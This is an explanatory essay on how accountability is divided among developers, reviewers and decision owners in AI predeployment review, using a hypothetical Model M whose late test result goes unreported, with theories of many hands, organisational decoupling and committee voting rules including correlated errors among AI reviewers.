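# Accountability in AI predeployment review: how responsibility is shared among developers, reviewers and decision owners

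## What predeployment review is and who takes part

Predeployment review is the examination of an AI system, and of the case for using it, before it is deployed. Staff at the company that built the system start by running tests, writing up the results and arguing over them. Executives, a board committee, outside testing firms and government bodies may then take part, each with different information and very different powers. At the end, someone decides whether to deploy the system.

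That decision has more than two possible answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists options including a gradual release, access for selected users only, and hosting, where the model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it remotely. It also notes that EU rules require a company to explain in its report on the model why it decided to go ahead.

A company may use a model itself for months before anyone outside can, which makes the "before" in "before deployment" harder to define than "deploy". This earlier use is called internal deployment. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, most earlier writing reserves the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. They instead include any model that carries out privileged tasks inside the company, such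 as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even when the public can use the same model. Under the narrower definition, a model stops being internally deployed on the day it launches, even if it is still editing the code that trains its successor.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use also lacks the signals that come from public use, where users notice when a product misbehaves and the company often fixes it. Law has begun to cover internal use, and Charnock and colleagues summarise two instruments. SB 53, a Californian law, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing and evaluating other models. They say that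 neither instrument specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose.

Review can start even before training. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend doing a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and going ahead only once leadership is satisfied. But predeployment review cannot find every risk. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed that some risks appear only after deployment, partly because other firms modify a model and partly because people use it in ways nobody intended.

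### Model M

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the roles. A company trains Model M, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at writing and running code, uses it internally for three months, and then releases it to the public.

| Step | Who produces evidence | Who reviews it | Who decides | Who oversees the decision | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Training team, with a forecast based on smaller models | Safety review group | Head of research | Chief executive | Nobody |
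| Internal deployment | Evaluation team, with first test results | Safety review group and security team | Head of research | Chief executive | A regulator, through a quarterly summary |
| Public release | Evaluation team, plus an outside evaluator with two weeks' access | Safety review group and security team | Launch executive | Safety committee of the board | A government testing body; the public, through a published report |

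Companies divide the work differently and use other names, but most review terms fit into this table. The decision owner is the person or body with authority to approve, delay or refuse a deployment. For the public release of Model M, that is the launch executive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on control over frontier AI, argues that only a named individual should hold this role, because someone must be available afterwards to explain the decision. A committee can spread responsibility so widely that no member feels they made the decision. But many organisations leave such decisions to a body, so the term has to cover both.

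A reviewer examines the evidence and gives a judgement. In this company the safety review group does advisory review: the launch executive may read its objection, disagree and release the model anyway. The security team has a blocking right on one matter. If it finds that an outsider could steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is), it can stop the launch without anyone else's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress this difference. They do not count the power to recommend a stop as control, and they regard a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as only a claim. The second point seems right as a warning about powers that exist only on paper, though a blocking right may also go unused because people fix problems before anyone needs to use it. They concede something similar, since they think the number of decisions changed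 after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops.

The reviewers of Model M have three things in front of them.

One piece of evidence in the review is a test result to compare with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The company has built ten simulated computer networks for this test. A model that can break into five or more of them without human help needs the stronger safeguards before release. Model M broke into two, which is below the threshold.

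The safety case comes next. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) traces the form to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. For Model M, the argument is roughly that the model is well below the threshold, that filters catch most attempts to misuse the skill it does have, and that staff will watch for suspicious accounts after launch. Because the argument applies only to the stated use, a safety case for a chat service does not carry over to a version of Model M that works unattended for days on a customer's servers.

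Residual risk is the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. The filters will miss some requests, and somebody may find a method of misuse that no tester tried. No review reduces this risk to zero, so the executive who owns the decision has to accept it, and does so by approving the launch.

### Two days before launch

The evaluation team gave Model M one hour for each simulated network. Two days before the launch, a tester repeats the exercise with ten hours for each, and the model breaks into five networks, exactly the threshold. But somebody had left a file containing a password in two of the five, and the model may have used it. The true score is therefore between three and five. Rerunning those two networks in parallel without the file would take ten hours.

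The tester reports all this to the evaluation team, which sees a broken test and adds the repair to its list. The team assumes that the safety review group will judge whether the score matters. The safety review group has received one line, "higher score on long run, possible fault in test", and is waiting for the evaluation team to send a corrected number. The outside evaluator saw the score of five in a shared results sheet that didn't mention the password file. Its two weeks are over, and it assumes the company wouldn't post such a number without looking into it. The launch executive is reading a summary from the previous week, which gives the score as two.

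Each of the three bodies has part of the result and reasonably believes that another is dealing with it. Nobody has lied, skipped an assigned task or been short of time.

A common recommendation is to agree early on who does what. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, proposes drawing up a matrix before deployment that identifies who is responsible for tasks such as validation, deployment approval, independent audit and incident response. It also warns that shared responsibility can turn into an "accountability vacuum" unless each party's share is explicit. That advice is sound, but the company that built Model M could have had such a matrix (the table above is most of one) and still have ended up in this situation. A matrix assigns the tasks that people foresaw, whereas a late result that might be either a dangerous ability or a misplaced file falls under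 validation, approval and incident response at once.

### Accountability, answerability, responsibility, liability

Explaining what went wrong with Model M requires a fairly strict notion of accountability. The one with the most influence on writing about AI comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and then judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

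Scholars disagreed about that last element. Some thought that reporting, debate and a verdict were enough. Bovens sided with those who also required that sanctions be possible, even if none are imposed, because otherwise an actor only provides information and commits itself to nothing. He chose the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen have no power to punish but still get people redress. These consequences include fines, resignations, damaging publicity and a veto over the actor's decision. A third party may impose them, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. One of Kun's examples of a forum is a manager who reviews the work of AI developers.

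In the case of Model M, the definition distinguishes relationships that look similar on an organisation chart. The launch executive is accountable to the board's safety committee, because the executive must defend the release before the committee, which can question the executive, order a delay or recommend dismissal. Company rules also require the executive to reply in writing to any objection from the safety review group, but the group can do nothing about a poor reply. The executive therefore owes the group only answerability, a duty to explain a decision to someone who cannot impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same distinction to written records of decisions. A record with a name on it provides answerability, but it becomes part of accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or a penalty.

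The line between answerability and accountability is less sharp than the two definitions suggest. If the outside evaluator may publish its findings, bad publicity is a consequence in Bovens's sense, and the company is to some degree accountable to the evaluator even though the evaluator cannot stop deployment. If the evaluator's contract forbids publication, the company is at most answerable to it. The company's public report on Model M establishes neither relation, because it gives no particular forum a right to ask questions. Bovens treats that kind of transparency only as a precondition of accountability.

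It is harder to say whether government testing in the United States counts as accountability. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing. Bovens accepts obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, so the framework's being voluntary does not rule it out. The case is weaker because the consequences are informal at best and it is unclear who the forum is. The testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A bill introduced on November 10 would make review compulsory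 and would generally make deployment conditional on carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations, which would make the arrangement accountability in the full sense.

Bovens's definition of accountability is an awkward fit for review before launch, because in it the actor acts first and explains afterwards. He does allow for cases in between, such as ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and may have to change it. The launch executive's appearance before the safety committee resembles that case. But when the safety review group comments on a draft launch plan, it is helping to make the decision, which Bovens would keep separate from accountability. Reviewers can also be actors who owe an explanation, but the table for Model M has no column for the body that questions the safety review group if it misses something.

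Responsibility and liability are also distinct ideas. Suppose that Model M launches on schedule and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. Many people contributed causally, including the engineer who set the one-hour limit months earlier. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and fault. If one hour was the normal limit and nobody had reason to doubt it, the engineer is part of the cause but not at fault. The people who failed to follow up on the doubtful result are more likely to be to blame. The launch executive must explain the launch to the board despite never having seen the figure of five. Legal liability, the duty to pay damages or accept a penalty, may fall on the company as a whole. Cooper and colleagues note that institutions often designate people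 as accountable or liable who did not directly cause the harm, because of their rank, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay.

The accountability relations around one decision together form an accountability network. The phrase is only a description here, and no author appears to have given it a fixed meaning for AI review. Harlow and Rawlings, in *Promoting Accountability in Multi-Level Governance*, applied it to the European Union, where they saw courts, ombudsmen and similar bodies begin to depend on one another and share a professional ethos. Each of these bodies specialised in one method of holding others to account. Harlow and Rawlings's networks consist of forums, whereas the network around Model M also includes the actors who must answer to the forums. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, described in *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions'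 About AI* (2025), is an unrelated fellowship programme for journalists.

Model M's network connects the launch executive to the board, the company to the regulator, and the outside evaluator to the readers of its report, but none of these connections requires anyone to explain, before the launch, what happened to the tester's result. If harm follows, the board will have to work out which of the many contributors should answer for it, a difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands.

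## Theories of accountability when many people share a decision

The phrase "problem of many hands" comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It refers to the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government policy when so many contribute to it. People usually respond by blaming whoever stands highest in the chain of authority or by blaming the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means.

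*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a restatement that also covers companies, gives fuller reasons. Suppose that Model M does help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and the chief executive resigns. That is unfair if the chief executive could not have prevented the break-in. If the chief executive instead "takes full responsibility" in a speech and stays in the job, the blame has no effect. If only the company is fined, everyone in it is treated as equally guilty or equally excused, including the tester who reported the problem. Either way, people have less incentive to act responsibly, because the penalty has little to do with what they did.

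Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to making fines the only response. Philosophers have argued at length about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but he thinks the answer has little practical importance. A court can fine a company either way, and the company's members will feel the fine and have to carry out the reforms.

He instead examines people one at a time. A person is responsible for an outcome if their action or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Almost everyone involved in a large failure can offer an excuse on one of these grounds, so much of the theory is about which excuses to accept.

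The launch executive might say that if they had refused to approve Model M, the company would have found someone else to do it. Thompson rejects this because every possible replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been sufficient to produce it. The executive might also say that they never saw the score of five. For Thompson, ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and the excuse fails if the executive should have expected mistakes of this kind. An experienced executive with a week-old summary two days before a launch probably should have. If the executive says that the launch date left no choice, Thompson's kind of reply would be that it left fewer choices, since a ten-hour rerun would still have fitted into the two days.

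Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. An investigator could find out who posted the score of five and left out the password file, and who let the launch go ahead with the score unresolved, even though nobody at the company caused "the attack on the hospital" in any simple sense.

Some philosophers think that Thompson overstated the original problem. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that others have concluded too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in principle when people act jointly, and they attribute that conclusion mainly to the method used to reach it. Model M gives them some support, since the company's messages would show who knew what and when. But the messages cannot resolve a problem that Thompson stresses in his later work, which is that the individual faults are much smaller than the harm. Failing to follow up a doubtful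 score is a small fault, while a hospital being unable to treat its patients is a very large harm, and all the small faults together do not add up to one large enough to match it.

For that remainder, Thompson looks to the people who could have changed the organisation. Past designers may have left, and those who noticed a flaw may have lacked the power to fix it, so he wants organisations to appoint overseers who monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure. At the company that built Model M, an overseer might have asked months earlier how a result that arrives after the last summary should reach the launch executive. Overseers need independence, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. Thompson acknowledges this tension, as well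 as the irony of adding people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

### Several forums and several meanings

Additional overseers may not want the same things as the existing ones. *Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) distinguishes five things people mean when they call an organisation accountable. Each could lead overseers to demand something different from the company that built Model M.

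| Meaning | An organisation is accountable if it... | Who might insist on this for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | reveals the facts about what it has done | The outside evaluator, who wants the doubtful score published |
| Liability | faces consequences for its performance | The board, which wants to tie bonuses to a safe launch |
| Controllability | does what those in charge of it want | The chief executive, who has announced a date |
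| Responsibility | follows laws, rules and professional norms | The regulator, which wants the company to follow its written test procedure |
| Responsiveness | meets the needs of the people it serves | Customers, who are waiting for a better coding model |

Koppell argues that such expectations can conflict, and that the conflict makes an organisation less effective. He calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case study is ICANN, the corporation that administers the internet's address directory. ICANN was then four years old and had already been heavily criticised.

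An organisation in this position can end up satisfying nobody. The written procedure for Model M uses the one-hour test, which gave a score of two. The evaluator thinks openness requires publishing a ten-hour score that may be wrong. An executive who publishes a vague sentence about "further testing" and postpones the launch by a day meets neither demand and also annoys customers.

ICANN is a single, young and unusual organisation, so it is weak evidence for a general claim. Private corporations normally answer to their members or shareholders, to customers who can go to a competitor, and to regulators or courts. Mueller (2009) argues in *ICANN Inc* that ICANN answers to none of these, and that it has responded to complaints by creating more opportunities for public comment and review. An organisation can therefore have many critics but hardly anyone who can impose consequences on it. Koppell's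 diagnosis would suggest deciding which demands take priority, whereas Mueller's would suggest finding a forum with the power to impose consequences. AI companies do have shareholders and competitors, so Koppell's concern may apply to them better than Mueller's, although shareholders and competitors often push for speed.

But the evaluation team, the safety review group and the outside evaluator all wanted an accurate score, so conflicting demands do not explain what happened to the tester's result.

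### Formal structure and daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation that comes closer. It begins by noting that researchers who studied organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings did not fit the standard theory in the sociology of organisations, which held that organisations have departments, procedures and reporting lines because these coordinate work efficiently.

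Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt many of these structures because society regards them as proper. Laws, public opinion, professional training and the courts' definition of negligence create these expectations. An organisation with the expected department gains legitimacy and becomes more likely to survive, whether or not the department does anything useful.

But conforming to these expectations often gets in the way of the work, so organisations let a gap open between their formal structure and people's daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They also inspect and evaluate less, and rely on confidence and good faith instead. The outside evaluator and the evaluation team treated the doubtful score in much the same way, each trusting somebody else to look into it.

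The company's safety review group may have been a sound structure that failed once, when an unusual result came in, rather than one set up for show. The theory is hard to test from outside because a review group that never changes a launch may be decoupled from the real decisions, or developers may be fixing the problems before the group meets. Someone inside the company could check whether the group gets its results before executives set the launch date, and what happened to its last ten objections.

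Meyer and Rowan distinguish organisations shaped mainly by social expectations from those shaped by the technical demands of production. An AI company is partly both. A score on ten simulated networks is easier to inspect than a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable, so if the theory is right, decoupling (the gap between formal procedures and actual practice) should be worse in reviews that rest on such judgements.

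### When control and accountability come apart

A review group can be closely involved in the real work and still answer for things it cannot affect. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theory paper by Grote, Parker and Crowston for the Academy of Management Review, starts from the principle that people should answer only for what they can control. Control here means understanding a situation well enough to predict it and being able to influence it, although in management research the word often means a boss's power over subordinates. The paper uses Bovens's definition of accountability. Accountability gives people who have control a reason to use it to prevent harm.

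Accountability and control do not always belong to the same person. A doctor may have to answer to patients for a diagnosis that depends on an AI tool the doctor does not understand. A doctor in this position wants to prevent harm but can't. Someone who has control without accountability may use it purely in their own interest. Both problems arise together when the person with control passes the accountability to someone without it.

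Grote and colleagues cite earlier studies that give the principle some support. Accountability causes less stress in people who have more autonomy at work, and it reduces decision-makers' biases only if they understand those biases.

Grote and colleagues find that who can control an AI system depends on how much the system adapts on its own.

| Kind of system | Who controls the outcomes of its use | Who answers for those outcomes | Who answers for the system working properly |
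|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and explainable | Users, if the final decision is theirs | Users | Developers |
| Trained with many parameters, then frozen | Users in part at best; developers in part, by limiting how people use it | Developers | Developers |
| Still learning from new data | Users not at all; developers in part, through intense testing and monitoring | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers cannot get enough control |

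People are accountable under each entry only if they actually have the means of control listed for them. A user of a simple system, for example, is not accountable for its mistakes if the developers never explained how it works. As systems get harder to control, accountability moves from users to developers, and finally to the senior managers who asked the developers to build something beyond their control. This gives the managers a reason to set up proper testing and seek independent oversight.

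Model M fits partly into two rows. Its weights are frozen at release, which puts it in the middle row, but its developers cannot fully explain or predict its behaviour, which Grote and colleagues associate with the last row.

The theory concerns developers, users and their managers, but it extends easily to internal reviewers. Two days before the launch, the launch executive was accountable to the board and had the authority to delay, but lacked control in the relevant sense because they did not know about the score. The evaluation team could rerun the test at any time, but nobody was in a position to ask why it hadn't.

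If people answer only for what they control, an executive can escape accountability by staying ignorant. Grote and colleagues partly close this loophole by making senior managers answer for whether their staff have the means of control. Thompson's rule about negligent ignorance would close it further.

Their remedy is less convincing than their diagnosis. They want developers, users and managers to decide together who controls what and who answers for what, without one firm dictating the rules. The parties should look for arrangements that benefit all of them, since otherwise each will seek the most control and the least accountability. Sharing information, taking the other side's perspective and treating accountability as a common norm should make this easier. In one example, researchers and a public health agency built a Covid contact-tracing tool together and chose a model everyone could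 understand over a slightly more accurate one.

That worked for two partners with a common purpose, but Model M has many thousands of customers who will never meet its developers, and the company sets the terms. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often get their way, and mention the US road safety regulator's frustrated attempts to find out how Tesla's Autopilot works. They hope a shared norm will restrain such parties, but they have no data of their own and offer this as one of six propositions for others to test. They also leave aside malicious uses of AI, so the theory has little bearing on the criminal who attacks the hospital.

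### Three lines

Many companies, especially banks, already divide these duties according to the three-lines model. The first line is the operating teams, which run the business and own the risks it creates. The second is a risk function, which sets rules, gives advice and challenges the operating teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board independently of management.

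In a 2023 article, *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett suggested how AI companies could adopt the model. Research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in areas such as risk management and compliance the second, and internal audit again the third. He argued that the model could expose risks that nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. The article proposes this arrangement but does not test it in an AI company.

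At the company that built Model M, the security team and the safety review group belong in the second line. The evaluation team is harder to place. It produces evidence for the research managers, which suggests the first line, but its job is to find problems those managers may prefer not to have, which suggests the second. The company has no internal audit, which would be the third line. A few months before the dispute over a score, internal auditors could have traced what happened to a previous launch's late results. They could also have questioned the safety review group about anything it missed, which nobody at the company does now. They would not have settled the dispute in two days, and that would not have been their job. Of all the bodies in these theories, internal audit comes closest to Thompson's overseers.

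Critics say the three lines model can diffuse responsibility. Operating teams may take less care because the risk function will check their work, the risk function may rely on what the operating teams report, and both may assume that an audit will find whatever they miss. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards complained in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability.

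On paper, the model makes the first line alone the owner of the risk, so a defender could argue that banks that let responsibility spread were misusing it. But the evaluation team and the safety review group also had separate duties on paper, and each still waited for the other. How much a second check adds in practice depends on whether it tends to miss the same things as the first.

### One named person

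Rosenbacke and colleagues call for a named decision owner as part of a wider proposal that every AI developer publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must identify the decision owner, give the date the arrangement began or will begin, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a mechanism for stopping. Someone must have used that mechanism or tested it under independent observation, or the company must admit that neither has happened. These requirements are meant to rule out answers that a communications department could write.

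For Model M, an acceptable answer might name the launch executive and give 1 March as the date that person received the power to refuse a launch. It might also report forty recorded decisions, of which reviewers challenged nine and the company changed three, and describe a drill in which the security team halted a launch while an outsider watched. "Our safety review group carefully considers every launch" would not be acceptable, because it includes no name, date, record of decisions or drill.

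The company would have to start a written record of each decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and eventually what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The summary would name anyone who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

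The evidence for all this is modest. Rosenbacke and colleagues derive their proposals from older practices and note that governance theory, including Meyer and Rowan's, leads to similar conditions. They acknowledge that none of the theories shows that the proposals would work. They also list fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the flight recorder, as illustrations rather than evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. Because the examples were chosen to illustrate principles, they cannot show how often named ownership fails. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review and declare that they have an interest in companies adopting it. The authors report that they received no funding for the paper.

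One objection to naming a decision owner is that complex failures do not trace to one person, and Thompson's point about small faults and large harms supports it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that some failures won't trace to one person or one decision, however good the record is. They reply that naming an owner has the narrower purpose of stopping a decision from disappearing into a committee. The record would also cover earlier decisions that made the release hard to stop, such as the choice of evaluations. After a serious failure, a public review would examine the institution as well as the decision owner, and it would judge how the person decided rather than how things turned out. An executive could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that ended badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without giving a written reason.

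This answers the charge that the proposal makes one person guilty of everything, but it does less to prevent that person from getting all the blame anyway. After an attack on a hospital, newspapers and politicians will know who the owner is and may not wait for a review of the process. A company could also give the title to someone with no real power to delay a launch, which is what Grote and colleagues describe as accountability without control. Rosenbacke and colleagues require that the owner have defined authority. They also accept that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. In predeployment review, an executive might similarly delay too many launches, which may be tolerable, or avoid hearing about doubts that would have to go into the record, which is much worse.

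Naming an owner seems worthwhile on balance, because it at least settles who decided. But Model M already had a named owner, and it made no difference because the launch executive never learned of the score. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that companies publish in advance what must be finished before the next step, which could include resolving specified uncertainties or explicitly accepting them. That would have helped more, because somebody would have had to tell the launch executive about the password file, and the executive would have had to wait ten hours for the rerun or sign a statement accepting a score anywhere between three and five.

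## Models of how several reviewers catch or miss a danger

Suppose the launch executive does hear about the password file, and asks three reviewers whether Model M is safe to release. Two approve and one objects. The decision then depends on the company's rule for combining their answers, and economists have worked out which mistakes different rules produce.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) observed that everyone who judges projects rejects some good ones and accepts some bad ones. They compared two ways of arranging the judges. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and passes the ones it likes to a higher bureau, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects goes to a second firm, so it needs only one approval. The hierarchy stood for a bureaucratic economy and the polyarchy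 for a market economy, though Sah and Stiglitz thought the analysis also applied inside large companies.

Suppose each judge approves a project with probability p. The hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, because the second judge can accept a project that the first rejects. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive unless p is 0 or 1, so the polyarchy accepts more projects of every kind. It therefore rejects fewer good projects but also accepts more bad ones.

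In predeployment review, a good project is a model that is safe to release. If two reviewers judge independently and each approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, a hierarchy, in which both must approve, passes 81% of the safe models and 9% of the dangerous ones. A polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, passes 99% of the safe models and 51% of the dangerous ones.

Here, "hierarchy" means only a structure in which every reviewer has the right to block. Many companies with a steep organisation chart don't have such a structure. If the launch executive can overrule everyone, the reviewers form neither a hierarchy nor a polyarchy, because none of their answers is binding.

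A company can create a polyarchy without intending to. Suppose it may choose its own outside evaluator and needn't mention any who objected. If the first one objects, the company hires another, and it launches as soon as one approves. With three evaluators of the kind just described to choose from, it will get an approval for 65.7% of dangerous models. Every evaluator may be honest and strict, but readers of the published report will see only one favourable judgement. The same thing can happen across an industry. In Sah and Stiglitz's example of a polyarchy, one firm turns down a product idea and another takes it up. If several companies can build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each decides for itself whether to release its model, one approval is enough to release that ability.

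### Three reviewers

A second paper by Sah and Stiglitz, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), extends the calculation to committees of any size, with any number of approvals required. The figures below apply its formula to hypothetical reviewers. Each works independently, catches a real danger with probability 0.7 and raises a false alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
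|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 70% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, all must agree to block | 34.3% | 0.1% |

When any one reviewer can block a model, a dangerous model gets through only if all three miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But a safe model also needs approval from all three, which happens only 72.9% of the time. The bottom row shows the polyarchy, which is what a company gets by shopping for an evaluator. It catches about half as many dangers as a single reviewer would.

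Majority rule does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it still misses more than a fifth of the dangers. Whether the company should accept that depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model of this kind is dangerous. Compared with majority rule, letting any one reviewer block would stop an extra 18.9% of the dangerous models, or about 0.9% of all launches. It would also stop an extra 24.3% of the safe ones, or about 23% of all launches. That is about 24 safe launches delayed for each extra dangerous one stopped, so letting any one reviewer block is better if the harm from a dangerous release is more than about 24 times the cost of a wrongful delay.

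The executive with two approvals and one objection can reach the same number by comparing how often that split occurs for safe and dangerous models. Three reviewers split this way on 24.3% of safe models and 18.9% of dangerous ones, so the split lowers the chance of danger slightly, from 5% to about 3.9%. The lone objector is probably wrong, but about a 1 in 25 chance of danger is too high when the harm is large enough. That is the reason to let the objector block deployment anyway, and it is also why companies might fit the form of review to the kind of risk.

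In Sah and Stiglitz's model, majority rule is best when reviewers are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one and the stakes of the two errors are equal. A company should require more than a majority when bad projects are common or costly and reviewers are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one.

Adding reviewers can ease the trade-off between missing dangerous models and blocking safe ones. With five reviewers of the same quality and a rule that any two objections block, the committee stops 96.9% of dangerous models and only 8.1% of safe ones. That detection rate is close to the best in the table, and the rule with the best rate blocks more than three times as many safe models. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, cites earlier work concluding that intermediate structures can achieve trade-offs that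 no pure hierarchy or polyarchy can, but have to consult more decision makers. Sah and Stiglitz say that perfect decisions would be easy if evaluation cost nothing, since an organisation could keep adding members. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the members err independently.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose Model M's dangerous ability appears only after six hours of work on a network. Every reviewer who relies on the one-hour test will miss it, however careful they are. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several reviewers make because they share data, methods or assumptions.

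Even a small number of common-cause errors can greatly increase how many dangerous models get through. Suppose each hypothetical reviewer still misses 30% of dangers, but a fifth of those misses are common-cause errors, so all three reviewers miss the same 6% of dangers. Each reviewer also misses another 24% separately, and these misses coincide by chance for about 1.4% of dangers. If any one reviewer can block a model, detection falls from 97.3% to about 92.6% (the exact figure shifts by a tenth or two of a percentage point depending on how the shared and separate misses overlap). The number of dangerous models that get through almost triples. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, because they would all miss the same 6%.

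Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, put this into Sah and Stiglitz's framework and then measured it. In the simple version of their model, each reviewer's judgement mixes a component that all reviewers share with a component of their own. The share of the common component is the correlation ρ. As the committee grows, the private components cancel out, but the common one does not. If each member is right with probability p, where p is above one half, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

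Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this gives about 14%, so an endless supply of reviewers would cut a single reviewer's 20% error rate by less than a third.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for at least some AI reviewers. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items on four tasks with known answers: checking facts, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from plausible misconceptions. Across 174,384 votes, open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. When the same model voted several times, the typical correlation was close to 1. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model gained almost nothing, so a company that runs one AI reviewer three times still has, for most purposes, one reviewer.

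Li and Hai also found that a unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks when reviewers' votes are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In an extreme version of the three-reviewer example, the reviewers always catch or miss a danger together but raise false alarms independently, so a split vote can come only from a safe model. If all three approve, the chance of danger is about 2.1%, compared with about 0.2% for fully independent reviewers. Letting any one of them block a model catches only 70% of dangers, the same as one reviewer alone, and still blocks 27.1% of safe models.

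These results don't mean companies should put all their effort into measuring correlations. Li and Hai estimated error rates on half of their items, used them to choose a voting threshold, and tested that threshold on the other half. Setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is produced about 82% of the improvement over majority rule, even when they wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Accounting for shared errors produced the other 18%. However, the tasks were ordinary benchmarks and the voters were language models, so neither percentage applies directly to a safety review by people. Measuring how often human reviewers disagree also doesn't establish whether they are independent, since two people can disagree about many ordinary cases and still miss the same unusual one.

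### When reviewers rely on one another

Adding reviewers is a form of redundancy, which engineers use to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea to public administration in a 1969 article that opens with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and explained that all planes have such safety factors built in. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and said this made it reliable and adaptable. On this view, an agency that seems to duplicate another's work may be worth its cost. A company would be making the mistake Landau warned about if it cut its outside evaluator because its own evaluation team runs similar tests.

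But the parts of an aircraft don't know about one another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error (Sagan's name for common-cause error), social shirking and overcompensation. Social shirking means that people put in less effort because others are doing the same job. Overcompensation means taking larger risks because the extra protection makes them seem acceptable, as when a product team gives Model M access to more of a customer's systems because three groups will check the model.

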